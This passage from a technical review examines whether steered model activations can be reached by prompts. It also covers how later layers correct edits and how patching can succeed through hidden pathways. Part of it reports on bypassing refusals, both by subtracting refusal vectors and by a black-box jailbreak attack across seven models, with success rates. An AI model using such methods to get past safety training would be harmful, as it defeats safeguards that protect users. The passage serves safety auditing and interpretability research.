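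Their argument for a single layer is short. In most modern transformers, a layer turns x into x + f(LN(x)), where LN is layer normalisation and f is the layer's main computation. Since LN(x) has limited length, f(LN(x)) can't be longer than some bound M. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side is always within M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous function from a ball to itself has at least one fixed point, so some x solves the equation. A stack of layers has the same property, because each layer can produce any input to the next.

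To illustrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decodes into a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. They caution that the theorem doesn't apply directly to attacks with text prompts, because tokens provide only a fixed list of input vectors. Almost no steered state has a matching input made of tokens, although every one has a match when the vectors can be chosen freely. Both results hold regardless of what the model writes in those states.

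### Rounding makes collisions unavoidable

Both proofs treat activations as real numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers round them. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Ordinary 16-bit storage also breaks the assumption, even without quantization.

Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, there are 2^65,536 possible activations, or about 10^19,728. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Some 3,900-token prompts must therefore share a last-token activation. On a real computer, then, the probability-zero argument doesn't rule out a prompt that reaches a particular steered state. The count doesn't prove that such a prompt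 exists, because the prompts' activations may occupy only a small part of the space.

The prompts in collision tests are too few and too short to settle the question. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding activations to 8 bits. But the smallest distance between prompts' activations shrank as contexts got longer and rounding got coarser. Nikolaou and colleagues found that this distance leveled off with length in GPT-2 Small, so whether long prompts leave usable gaps between states may depend on the model.

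### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues then looked for matching prompts in three chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They subtracted a refusal vector to make the models answer harmful requests and added a persona vector to make them give malicious advice. They tested each vector on 10 prompts.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models. Given steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The activation at the first position depends on only one token, so SipIt can check every token in the vocabulary. If none matches, no prompt can match the steered activations position by position from the start. This test can't rule out a longer prompt that reaches the same states at later positions.

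They next replaced each steered activation with the nearest one that a token could produce. Even with strong edits, the resulting prompt was usually the original, sometimes with small errors, and it led to the unsteered answer.

A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues explains the result for small edits. SipIt still finds the right token if the edit is shorter than half the smallest distance between candidate activations. For large edits, a likely explanation is that the steering vector is almost perpendicular to the differences between the tokens' activations. If the candidates lie on a horizontal line and the edit moves one of them straight up, its starting point remains the nearest candidate however far it moves. An auditor learns little from the prompt with the nearest activation about which prompt would make the unsteered model behave most like the steered one.

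Other searches also failed to reproduce the steered states. An automatic prompt optimiser mostly produced instructions to repeat the steered answer, and in the example Mishra and colleagues print, the model still refused. They also placed 1 to 15 freely optimised vectors in front of the prompt, but these didn't reproduce the steered answers. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem suggests that this failure came from a limit of the search or the set-up, since their result lets one choose every input vector, including those of the original request.

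### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Enough examples of answered harmful requests can lead a chat model to answer another one. Mishra and colleagues used this to search among longer prompts. They placed 1 to 64 examples before a request, appended the steered model's answer, and compared the activations at the request and answer with the steered model's activations on the same text.

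In the Llama model, more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. The two were closest with no examples, even though the model refused less often after 32 or 64 examples. In the other two models, the distance stayed about the same or rose slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the vector overcome refusal by different mechanisms.

The distances don't establish this. Suppose steering moves an activation from (0, 0) to (0, 3), and the second number controls refusal. A prompt that moves the activation to (5, 3) changes refusal by the same amount, but ends up 5 away from the steered state, while a prompt that leaves the activation at (0, 0) is only 3 away. A long list of examples also changes the topic, the position of the request and much else, which all adds to the distance. Measuring the change along the refusal direction separately would be a better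 test.

The evidence that behaviour changed is also weak. Mishra and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the common refusal phrases on a list. In the 64-example setting, one answer they print responds to a request for a hacking program with "a social media program to promote a secure network". This answer would count as a success even though it doesn't give the user a hacking program.

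Mishra and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which models in-context examples and steering as two ways of changing how strongly a language model believes that a concept applies. Steering shifts the starting belief, while examples add evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew. Steering shifted that curve, and the theory could predict the shift on data it hadn't been fitted to. Mishra and colleagues object that there may be no list of examples that reproduces a steered state. But the theory describes behaviour, so it can be correct even if the two methods produce different activations.

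### The same proof for negligible noise

The theorem on random vectors sets no minimum size for the vector. Adding random noise a billionth as long as a typical activation almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt produces, yet the model will output the same tokens as before unless two candidates are almost exactly tied. The original prompt elicits this behaviour without the noise, so a state that no prompt produces doesn't imply behaviour that no prompt can elicit.

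Ordinary hardware already adds noise of this kind. A language model's activations can change slightly depending on which other inputs the computer processes in the same batch, so two runs of the same prompt may not match by the theorem's exact standard. For this reason, Mishra and colleagues accepted a token in their main SipIt runs if its activation was about ten times closer to the target than the next best candidate's, rather than requiring a distance of zero.

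They mostly limit their conclusion to internal behaviour and accept that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) might succeed through other states. But they write in the caption of their opening diagram that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", a claim their theorem doesn't imply.

### Exact, approximate and behavioural matches

An exact match requires r' = r̃. An approximate match requires only ‖r' − r̃‖ ≤ ε for some small tolerance ε. A behavioural match requires only that the two outputs agree on whatever the auditor measures, such as whether an answer is harmful, regardless of the activations. The theorems rule out exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave approximate ones to future work.

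In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers put a steered answer in a prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Although the copy gives the user no new information, the result shows that different internal states can produce identical text.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of last-layer activations into regions according to which token scores highest. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, every activation in a region leads to the same next token. A slice through this space in a small Qwen model shows extended regions for individual tokens, so two activations can be well apart and still lead to the same token.

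One can calculate how close is close enough. Let x be the final activation, let w_t be the output vector of the top token and w_i that of a rival, and let m be the top token's lead in score. Moving x by a distance ε changes the lead by at most ε‖w_t − w_i‖, so the top token stays ahead of that rival if

ε < m / ‖w_t − w_i‖.

If the top token's score leads a rival's by 2 and their output vectors are 5 apart, any shift in the final activation shorter than 0.4 keeps the top token ahead. A prompt whose final activation was this close to the steered one, within the limit for every rival at every step, would make the model write exactly what the steered model writes. At earlier layers, the auditor would also have to know how much the remaining layers magnify or shrink the difference.

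The set of prompt representations that leads to a given text shrinks exponentially as the text grows, and Meyer and colleagues prove that prompts of a fixed length can't produce most sufficiently long token sequences. Their proof assumes that a transformer can't distinguish inputs closer together than some finite precision. Unlike the theorem on steered states, this result limits outputs, but it applies to particular strings. A harmful answer can be worded in a great many ways, and an auditor would have to rule out all of them.

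Even if every prompt provably stays at least ε away from a steered state, some prompt might still produce the same behaviour from a distant state. This appears to be common, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large classes of different vectors at a single layer can't be told apart by their effects on the model's behaviour.

Researchers have had some success building edits that imitate prompts. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, if the other states stay fixed, editing a single token's activation can reproduce the output that an attention head would give after an extra prompt token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods don't work the way prompts do, and that edits imitate prompts better when their strength varies from token to token. Edits along a single direction still couldn't represent more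 complex instructions. An auditor who starts from a successful edit needs to find a prompt that imitates it, and neither method provides a way to do that.

### Prompt attacks and steering on the same models

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with a simple black-box attack on seven models, using 572 harmful requests. The figures give the share of answers without a refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Black-box attack | Steering |
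|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The scoring inflates these figures to an unknown degree, because it counts an evasive or useless answer as a success if the answer avoids the listed phrases. Even so, on five of the first six models, the black-box attack came within about six percentage points of steering or slightly exceeded it. An auditor who dismissed the steering results because no prompt reaches the steered states would have misjudged all six models, since users could get past their refusals without reaching those states.

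The last model is a version of Llama-3-8B trained with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations during training to teach it to behave safely anyway. Its score under the black-box attack fell from 0.928 to 0.000, while its score under steering fell only from 0.990 to 0.910. If the auditor had measured risk to users by steering alone, she would have missed almost all of the improvement against this attack.

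But the zero comes from one simple attack, which is not enough to establish suppression. A stronger prompt attack might still succeed against the retrained model. The steering score of 0.910 gives an attacker some reason to look for one, since the model can still answer harmful requests when an edit removes its refusals. Measuring how well the training protects against users would require testing the retrained model with attacks that adapt to it and judging the answers by their content.

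## How later layers pull steered states back

A steering edit at layer 16 of a 32-layer model passes through 16 more layers before the model picks a token. If those layers cancel the edit, an auditor who sees no change in behaviour learns little about the state she meant to test. If they move the edited activation towards the activations that ordinary text produces, the model may end up closer to normal operation than it was at the edited layer. Mishra and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact match between a steered state and a prompt's state, but it doesn't establish a minimum distance between them.

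*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's layers move disturbed activations back into regions that lead to coherent text. This would explain why steered models usually keep writing fluent sentences.

### Sending a circle through the layers

To test this, they trace a circle through a natural activation x and look at what a block of layers does to it. The circle is

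γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length one and u is a perpendicular direction of length one. At θ = 0 the point is x itself, at 90° it lies entirely along u, and at 180° it is −x. All the points have the same length, so any difference in how the layers treat them comes from their direction. The block f turns the circle into an output curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)).

Finlayson and colleagues measure two properties of this curve. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, so an activation that grows from length 10 to length 11 has a norm growth of 1.1. Speed is ‖dη/dθ‖, the distance the output moves per unit of rotation in the input. On a circle of radius 10, inputs one degree apart are separated by about 0.17. If the layers produce outputs 0.2 apart for two such inputs near x, but 0.8 apart for two elsewhere on the circle, a small edit changes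 the output much less near x.

An attracting basin is a part of the circle where speed is low, with a peak in speed on either side. Natural activations lie in such basins, with the peaks about 90° away. Low speed means only that nearby points spread apart less than points elsewhere. Showing that the layers draw activations in, as the word "attracting" implies, requires following the activations through the model.

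In some of these tests, Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text, leaving almost no context for attention to use. This isolates the feedforward part of each layer, which processes each token position on its own. An earlier experiment on GPT-2 Large supports focusing on this part. In *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually changed one prompt's activation into that of a prompt with a different last token. For some pairs, the output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly to the other prompt's output and stayed there. Holding the feedforward outputs constant removed these plateaus, the stretches where the output barely changed, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

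### Natural and synthetic activations

For comparison, Finlayson and colleagues generated two kinds of synthetic activations. They sampled Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, and made shuffled ones by mixing the coordinates of different natural activations. Both kinds fall in the same region of low norm growth as natural activations, but natural ones often sit on a small local peak within it. Natural activations generally grow as they pass through the layers, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. An activation can shrink only if a layer's output points partly against it, which rarely happens by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

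A threshold on norm growth can separate natural activations from synthetic ones. The usual score for such a classifier is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random natural activation above a random synthetic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best layer in each model, the AUROC for separating natural from Gaussian activations was 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B. At the last layer listed for each model, it was 0.555 for Llama and 0.478 for Qwen. An auditor using this method to flag off-distribution states would have to choose the layer in advance and test the method on steered activations, which start out natural and move in one direction.

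When a circle passes through two natural activations, speed rises between them, so each sits in its own basin with a barrier in between, whereas two synthetic activations generally share one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation. Barriers seem to build up over several layers, since Shinkle and Heimersheim found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that the boundaries also get sharper with more training and in larger models.

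The most direct evidence of correction comes from inserting synthetic activations at one layer. Over the next layers, their norm growth approaches that of natural activations, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the model routing them to more natural regions. But a state can match natural ones in norm growth while differing in most other respects. Some of this convergence might also happen without any correction, because every layer adds its own output and the inserted vector may make up a shrinking share of the total.

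### Moving one token into the refusal basin

If this account is right, steering works by carrying an activation over a barrier into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used a single difference-of-means refusal vector, although refusal may involve more than one direction. When the model answers "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lie in a basin on the compliant side, and for many of them there is a second, shallower basin further along the refusal direction. Its activations lie on the refusal side when it refuses to answer "How do I poison someone?"

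The researchers then asked about the sky again and edited only the first token position of the response, moving its activation to the point of lowest speed on the refusal side. The model refused, and activations at later, unedited positions also tended to fall on the refusal side.

This doesn't show that the displacement itself lasted from token to token, because the edit changes how the answer begins, and a model that has started a refusal will probably continue it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that an edit at layer 16 still had a structured effect on the same token at layer 31, but that replacing one token's activation had only a limited effect on the internal state at the next token. It recommends repeating the edit throughout the answer for a lasting effect.

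### English to Chinese at four strengths

Finlayson and colleagues ran a larger test by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, where a program can score the result from a single token. They built a difference-of-means vector from layer-16 activations on Wikipedia articles in the two languages. They compared four ways of choosing its strength:

- Untuned steering adds the vector as it is.
- Tuned steering uses the one strength that worked best on 1,000 other Wikipedia tokens.
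- Adaptive steering measures speed along the steering direction and moves each activation to the lowest point of another basin. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means that the output is already Chinese, it makes no edit.
- Oracle steering checks the outputs and picks the best strength for each token separately.

The table shows how often the model's top-scoring next token was Chinese or non-Chinese, for 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 of other web text. The remaining top-scoring tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

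| Strength | Wikipedia, non-Chinese | Wikipedia, Chinese | Web text, non-Chinese | Web text, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

Compared with tuned steering, the adaptive method lowered the non-Chinese share by 0.6 percentage points on Wikipedia and 1.6 on web text. The paper's headline 19% reduction is the relative reduction on web text. The gain is modest, but the method found good steering strengths from the geometry without using the outputs, which is evidence that the basins affect what the model writes.

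Even with the oracle, the top token was not Chinese in 4.43% of the Wikipedia cases. Finlayson and colleagues explain that some activations, mainly those partway through a word, never produced a non-English token at any strength they tried. This limit on steering was measured for one vector at one layer, and only for the next token. It may not apply to other controls, since Bhargava and colleagues found prompts that made even some very unlikely tokens rank first.

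A test at a single strength would have exaggerated the limit. At the tuned strength, 11.18% of Wikipedia tokens stayed non-Chinese, but a different strength would have made about 60% of those tokens Chinese. The best strength differs between inputs, so an auditor who compares only average results at each strength will mistake some reachable cases for unreachable ones.

### Edits that survive and edits that don't

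Basins describe the combined effect of several layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often added some of it back.

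The next layer can cancel an edit along some directions and amplify it along others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the layer's response to a small edit Δ as JΔ, where J is a matrix, so the total change is Δ + JΔ. Among the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, the response clustered around −1 times the edit for some and 0.5 times the edit for others. If the first number of an edit (3, 4) lay along a canceled direction and the second along an amplified one, the next layer would turn the edit into (0, 6), and an auditor would be testing a different edit from the one she applied.

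They suggest this could be why steering sometimes needs very large strengths, since the correction starts to weaken once the previous layer's output has more than doubled. But their experiments rescaled the layers' own outputs and didn't use steering vectors, and they found no such reversal in GPT-2. GPT-2 Large does have plateaus, so the two effects probably have at least partly different causes.

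Another possibility is that layers resist arbitrary edits more than meaningful ones. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction until activations near the end of the model changed by more than a set threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. Let a and b be the mixture's components along the two directions, each divided by the size of edit needed to cross the threshold along that direction alone. They fitted the crossing points to

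|a|^p + |b|^p = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the rescaled edit matters. If p is larger, the model is more sensitive to either direction alone than to a mixture, so a mixture needs a larger edit to have the same effect.

The median p was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts and 2.19 for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into recognisable concepts. Random directions and the other controls gave values near 2. The result for contrasting prompts held in all six models tested.

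The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. In a toy network with known true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were moderately misaligned with those features. The small value in language models may therefore come from imperfect directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider whether the plateaus arise because natural activations lie on a curved surface and the layers push small deviations back onto it.

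### Steering along the curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, adding a fixed vector can move them off it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a loop with the days in order.

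If the loop were a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday would be about 154° apart. The midpoint along the loop would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day.

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with points along each route. Steering along the curve, which they call manifold steering, moved probability smoothly from one day to the next, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. They also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and measured how far the outputs along each route strayed from it. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the straight line strayed 2.8 times as far on average.

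They then worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. For weekdays, the path they found fitted the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

Both routes have the same endpoints, so they differ mainly in what the model does between them. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods need labelled averages and a known cyclic or sequential structure, and offers a version that needs neither. Refusal has no obvious order like the days of the week, but *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved paths also work better than straight ones for several behavioural traits.

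### Testing an edit at one layer

A steering edit can change the layer where it is applied but fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering one layer along a happiness direction changed the measured happiness there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. An auditor who had tried only the single layer might have concluded that the direction has no influence on behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) edits several successive layers to stop later layers from undoing the edit.

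When an edit leaves behaviour unchanged, the auditor should check whether the displacement persists in later layers. If it has vanished, the model did not produce its answer from the state she meant to test. The negative result is more informative if the displacement persists.

Models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of trials, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer and gave a better one while the steering was still active. Four smaller models did so in less than 1% of trials. The off-topic text already written seems to trigger much of this recovery, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered model did. An auditor who scores only the opening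 of an answer would miss these recoveries.

When an edit does change behaviour, the steered state may have settled into a basin that ordinary prompts also reach. Harmful requests put Llama in the refusal basin without any steering, so prompts can also produce the refusal seen in the sky experiment. For a dangerous behaviour, the auditor would have to find prompts whose activations fall in the same basin and check that they lead to the same behaviour, even if the norm growth looks normal.

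Barriers also affect how well tests at a few steering strengths predict behaviour at the strengths between them. The output probably changes little between strengths 0.5 and 1 if both leave an activation in the same basin. If a barrier separates them, the behaviour can switch abruptly at a strength that differs from prompt to prompt. Measuring speed between the tested strengths can reveal such a barrier, but only for the prompts and directions the auditor measures.

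## When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An edit's effect can persist through the later layers and produce exactly the answer a researcher expected, but through a computation the model never performs on ordinary text. Such an edit reveals little about how the unmodified model works. This problem is best understood in activation patching, where researchers run a model on two inputs, a source and a target, and replace part of an activation in the target run with the same part from the source run. If the model then gives the source's answer, they usually conclude that it uses that part to compute its answer.

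### A combination that never occurs naturally

Suppose a model's decision depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and that h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input. They cancel, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. The target activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only the second number from the source to the target gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. The decision flips to the source's, which suggests that the model decides by using h₂. But on natural inputs h₂ never affects the decision. It did so here only because the patch stopped it from matching h₁.

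The example comes from *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models. Unnatural combinations in general are much harder to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes.

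They also measured how far three kinds of edit move activations away from natural ones. The first adds a difference-of-means vector, as in steering. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions along which patching produces a desired answer. All three moved activations further from natural ones than the baseline for natural activations. They tested each method in only one or two settings. They also point out that divergence doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

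### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edited activation is divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that natural inputs of the intended kind produce. Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim the experiment is meant to support. The clearest case is a change v that later computation ignores. If ψ is that computation and X is a set of activations, then v is in the behavioural null-space when

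ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

For example, if the later layers compute 2h₁, changing h₂ from 3 to 300 does not affect the output, however unnatural the resulting activation looks.

Pernicious divergence undermines the claim, often by activating a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which ordinary steering does this. It has three units:

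a = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

b = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

c = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if a + b + c is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the steering vector is the difference between the class means, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
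| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both class-B inputs into class A. It moves B2 through unit a, which the natural input A1 also activates, but it moves B1 only through unit c, which no natural input activates. A success rate of 100% would not show this difference.

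One proposed check is to move the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. This moves B1 + v to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is zero and the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. But B2 + v moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although it used a natural unit. The check can therefore reject an edit that activated no hidden pathway.

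### Side effects that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also change behaviour in contexts the experimenter didn't test. Suppose the network has a third answer, C, and receives a number t from elsewhere in the prompt. The scores are now a + b + 0.5c for A, 0.25 for B, and c + t − 1 for C, with ties going to the earlier letter.

For the steered input B1, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and t − 0.5. The network answers A, as intended, until t passes 0.75, and then switches to C. On natural inputs c is zero, so the network can't answer C until t passes 1.25. An auditor who tests only prompts with t below 0.75 sees the intended effect and no side effects, but when t is between 0.75 and 1.25, the steered network answers C, which the unsteered network would never do in that range.

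Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They note that ruling it out would require testing every context, so they recommend reporting how far an edit diverges and testing the edit in varied contexts.

### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Their proposed remedy applies to edits that researchers train, such as those found by DAS. If a patch should produce an activation meaning "plural subject, past tense", they average natural activations with those two properties to get a target h*. They then train the patch to bring the edited activation ĥ close to h*, by minimising

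½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*),

either alongside the usual objective or instead of it.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task with known features, replacing the usual objective with a version of the term cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Patches with less divergence were also more accurate on classes they hadn't been trained on. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

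The method needs labels for the properties an edit should change, and it penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues caution that an edit with a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. In the three-unit network, for instance, unit c becomes active when h₁ + h₂ exceeds h₃ + h₄. Both natural class-A activations sit exactly at that threshold, so even a tiny increase in h₁ + h₂ alone would activate the unit.

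### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already described a specific case in 2023. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this case combines two perpendicular directions. The model's activations differ between inputs along the first direction, but this has no effect on the output. Along the second, they are the same for all inputs, but changing them would change the output.

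Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for the source and −1 for the target, and the second is 0 for both. Patching the first number alone has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching the second alone has no effect because it is already the same in both. But a patch along the diagonal between them turns the target (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the output by moving the second number to a value it never naturally has. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the information, although the model uses neither number to carry it.

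Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that an edit isn't misleading just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore. A model might store a variable along the diagonal while later layers read only the second number. A patch along the diagonal would then move the variable the way the model does, even though half of the movement has no effect. They also disputed how often the illusion arises in practice. Both explanations of a patch's effect predict the same output, so the output alone can't show which is right.

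### Planting hidden pathways to create ground truth

To get cases where the answer is known, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each added unit measures the activation x at a later layer along a direction u and computes

max(0, u·x − b).

They set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an edit that pushes u·x above b activates it.

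They tested edits on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she". After each successful edit, they switched off the planted units and checked whether the decision flipped back. If it did, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

A test can be good at recognising unusual activations but still fail to identify which edits are misleading. Two measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. A score below 0.5 means that the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. The result depends partly on where they set the thresholds, and naturally occurring pathways might need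 larger edits.

Their own test looks at what happens after the edit. For each neuron in the later feedforward layers, they record its range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. They then rerun the edited model with every neuron confined to that range and calculate the hidden-pathway contribution:

HPC = (lead before confinement − lead after confinement) / typical natural lead,

where the lead is the chosen answer's advantage in score over the alternative, and negative results count as zero. If the lead falls from 4 to 1 and is usually 3 on natural inputs, HPC is 1.

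This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. Part of that success follows from the design. Liu and Chen defined the right answer by switching the planted units off, and confining a planted unit to its natural value of zero does almost the same thing.

The harder test spread each pathway over 128 existing neurons and kept every neuron within its natural range, so that only their combination was unnatural. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before confining the neurons to their natural ranges raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but on the pronoun task it was only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2.

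### Searching for an edit makes the problem worse

Edits found by optimisation often relied on the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes got more than half of their lead from planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. Any direction that gives the desired answer scores well in the optimisation, so the search can end on a planted pathway when that is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the direction belongs to the model's own mechanism.

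In GPT-2, at least 98.5% of the optimiser's successes came from pathways the model does not normally use. Penalising unnatural activations in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when the optimiser was barred from the directions the model normally uses. The optimiser then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still came from pathways the model does not normally use.

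The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful edits made with standard methods had an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural lead. The figure was at most 0.2% for difference-of-means vectors, the closest of these methods to ordinary steering.

Liu and Chen also ran DAS in Pythia-6.9B while barring it from the model's main direction of variation and the direction an earlier search had found. It produced 2,232 successes, none with an HPC above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' side of the dispute, since the model's real signal may extend over more directions than the experimenter excluded. In the same kind of search in Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the is/are task had an HPC above 1, and Liu and Chen treat these as possible cases of success through the wrong mechanism.

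The low rates don't rule out subtler pathways. At the same threshold, the test caught 80% to 94% of misleading edits when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The test also covers only feedforward neurons at the final token, so it could miss pathways that run through attention or other positions.

### Parasite features

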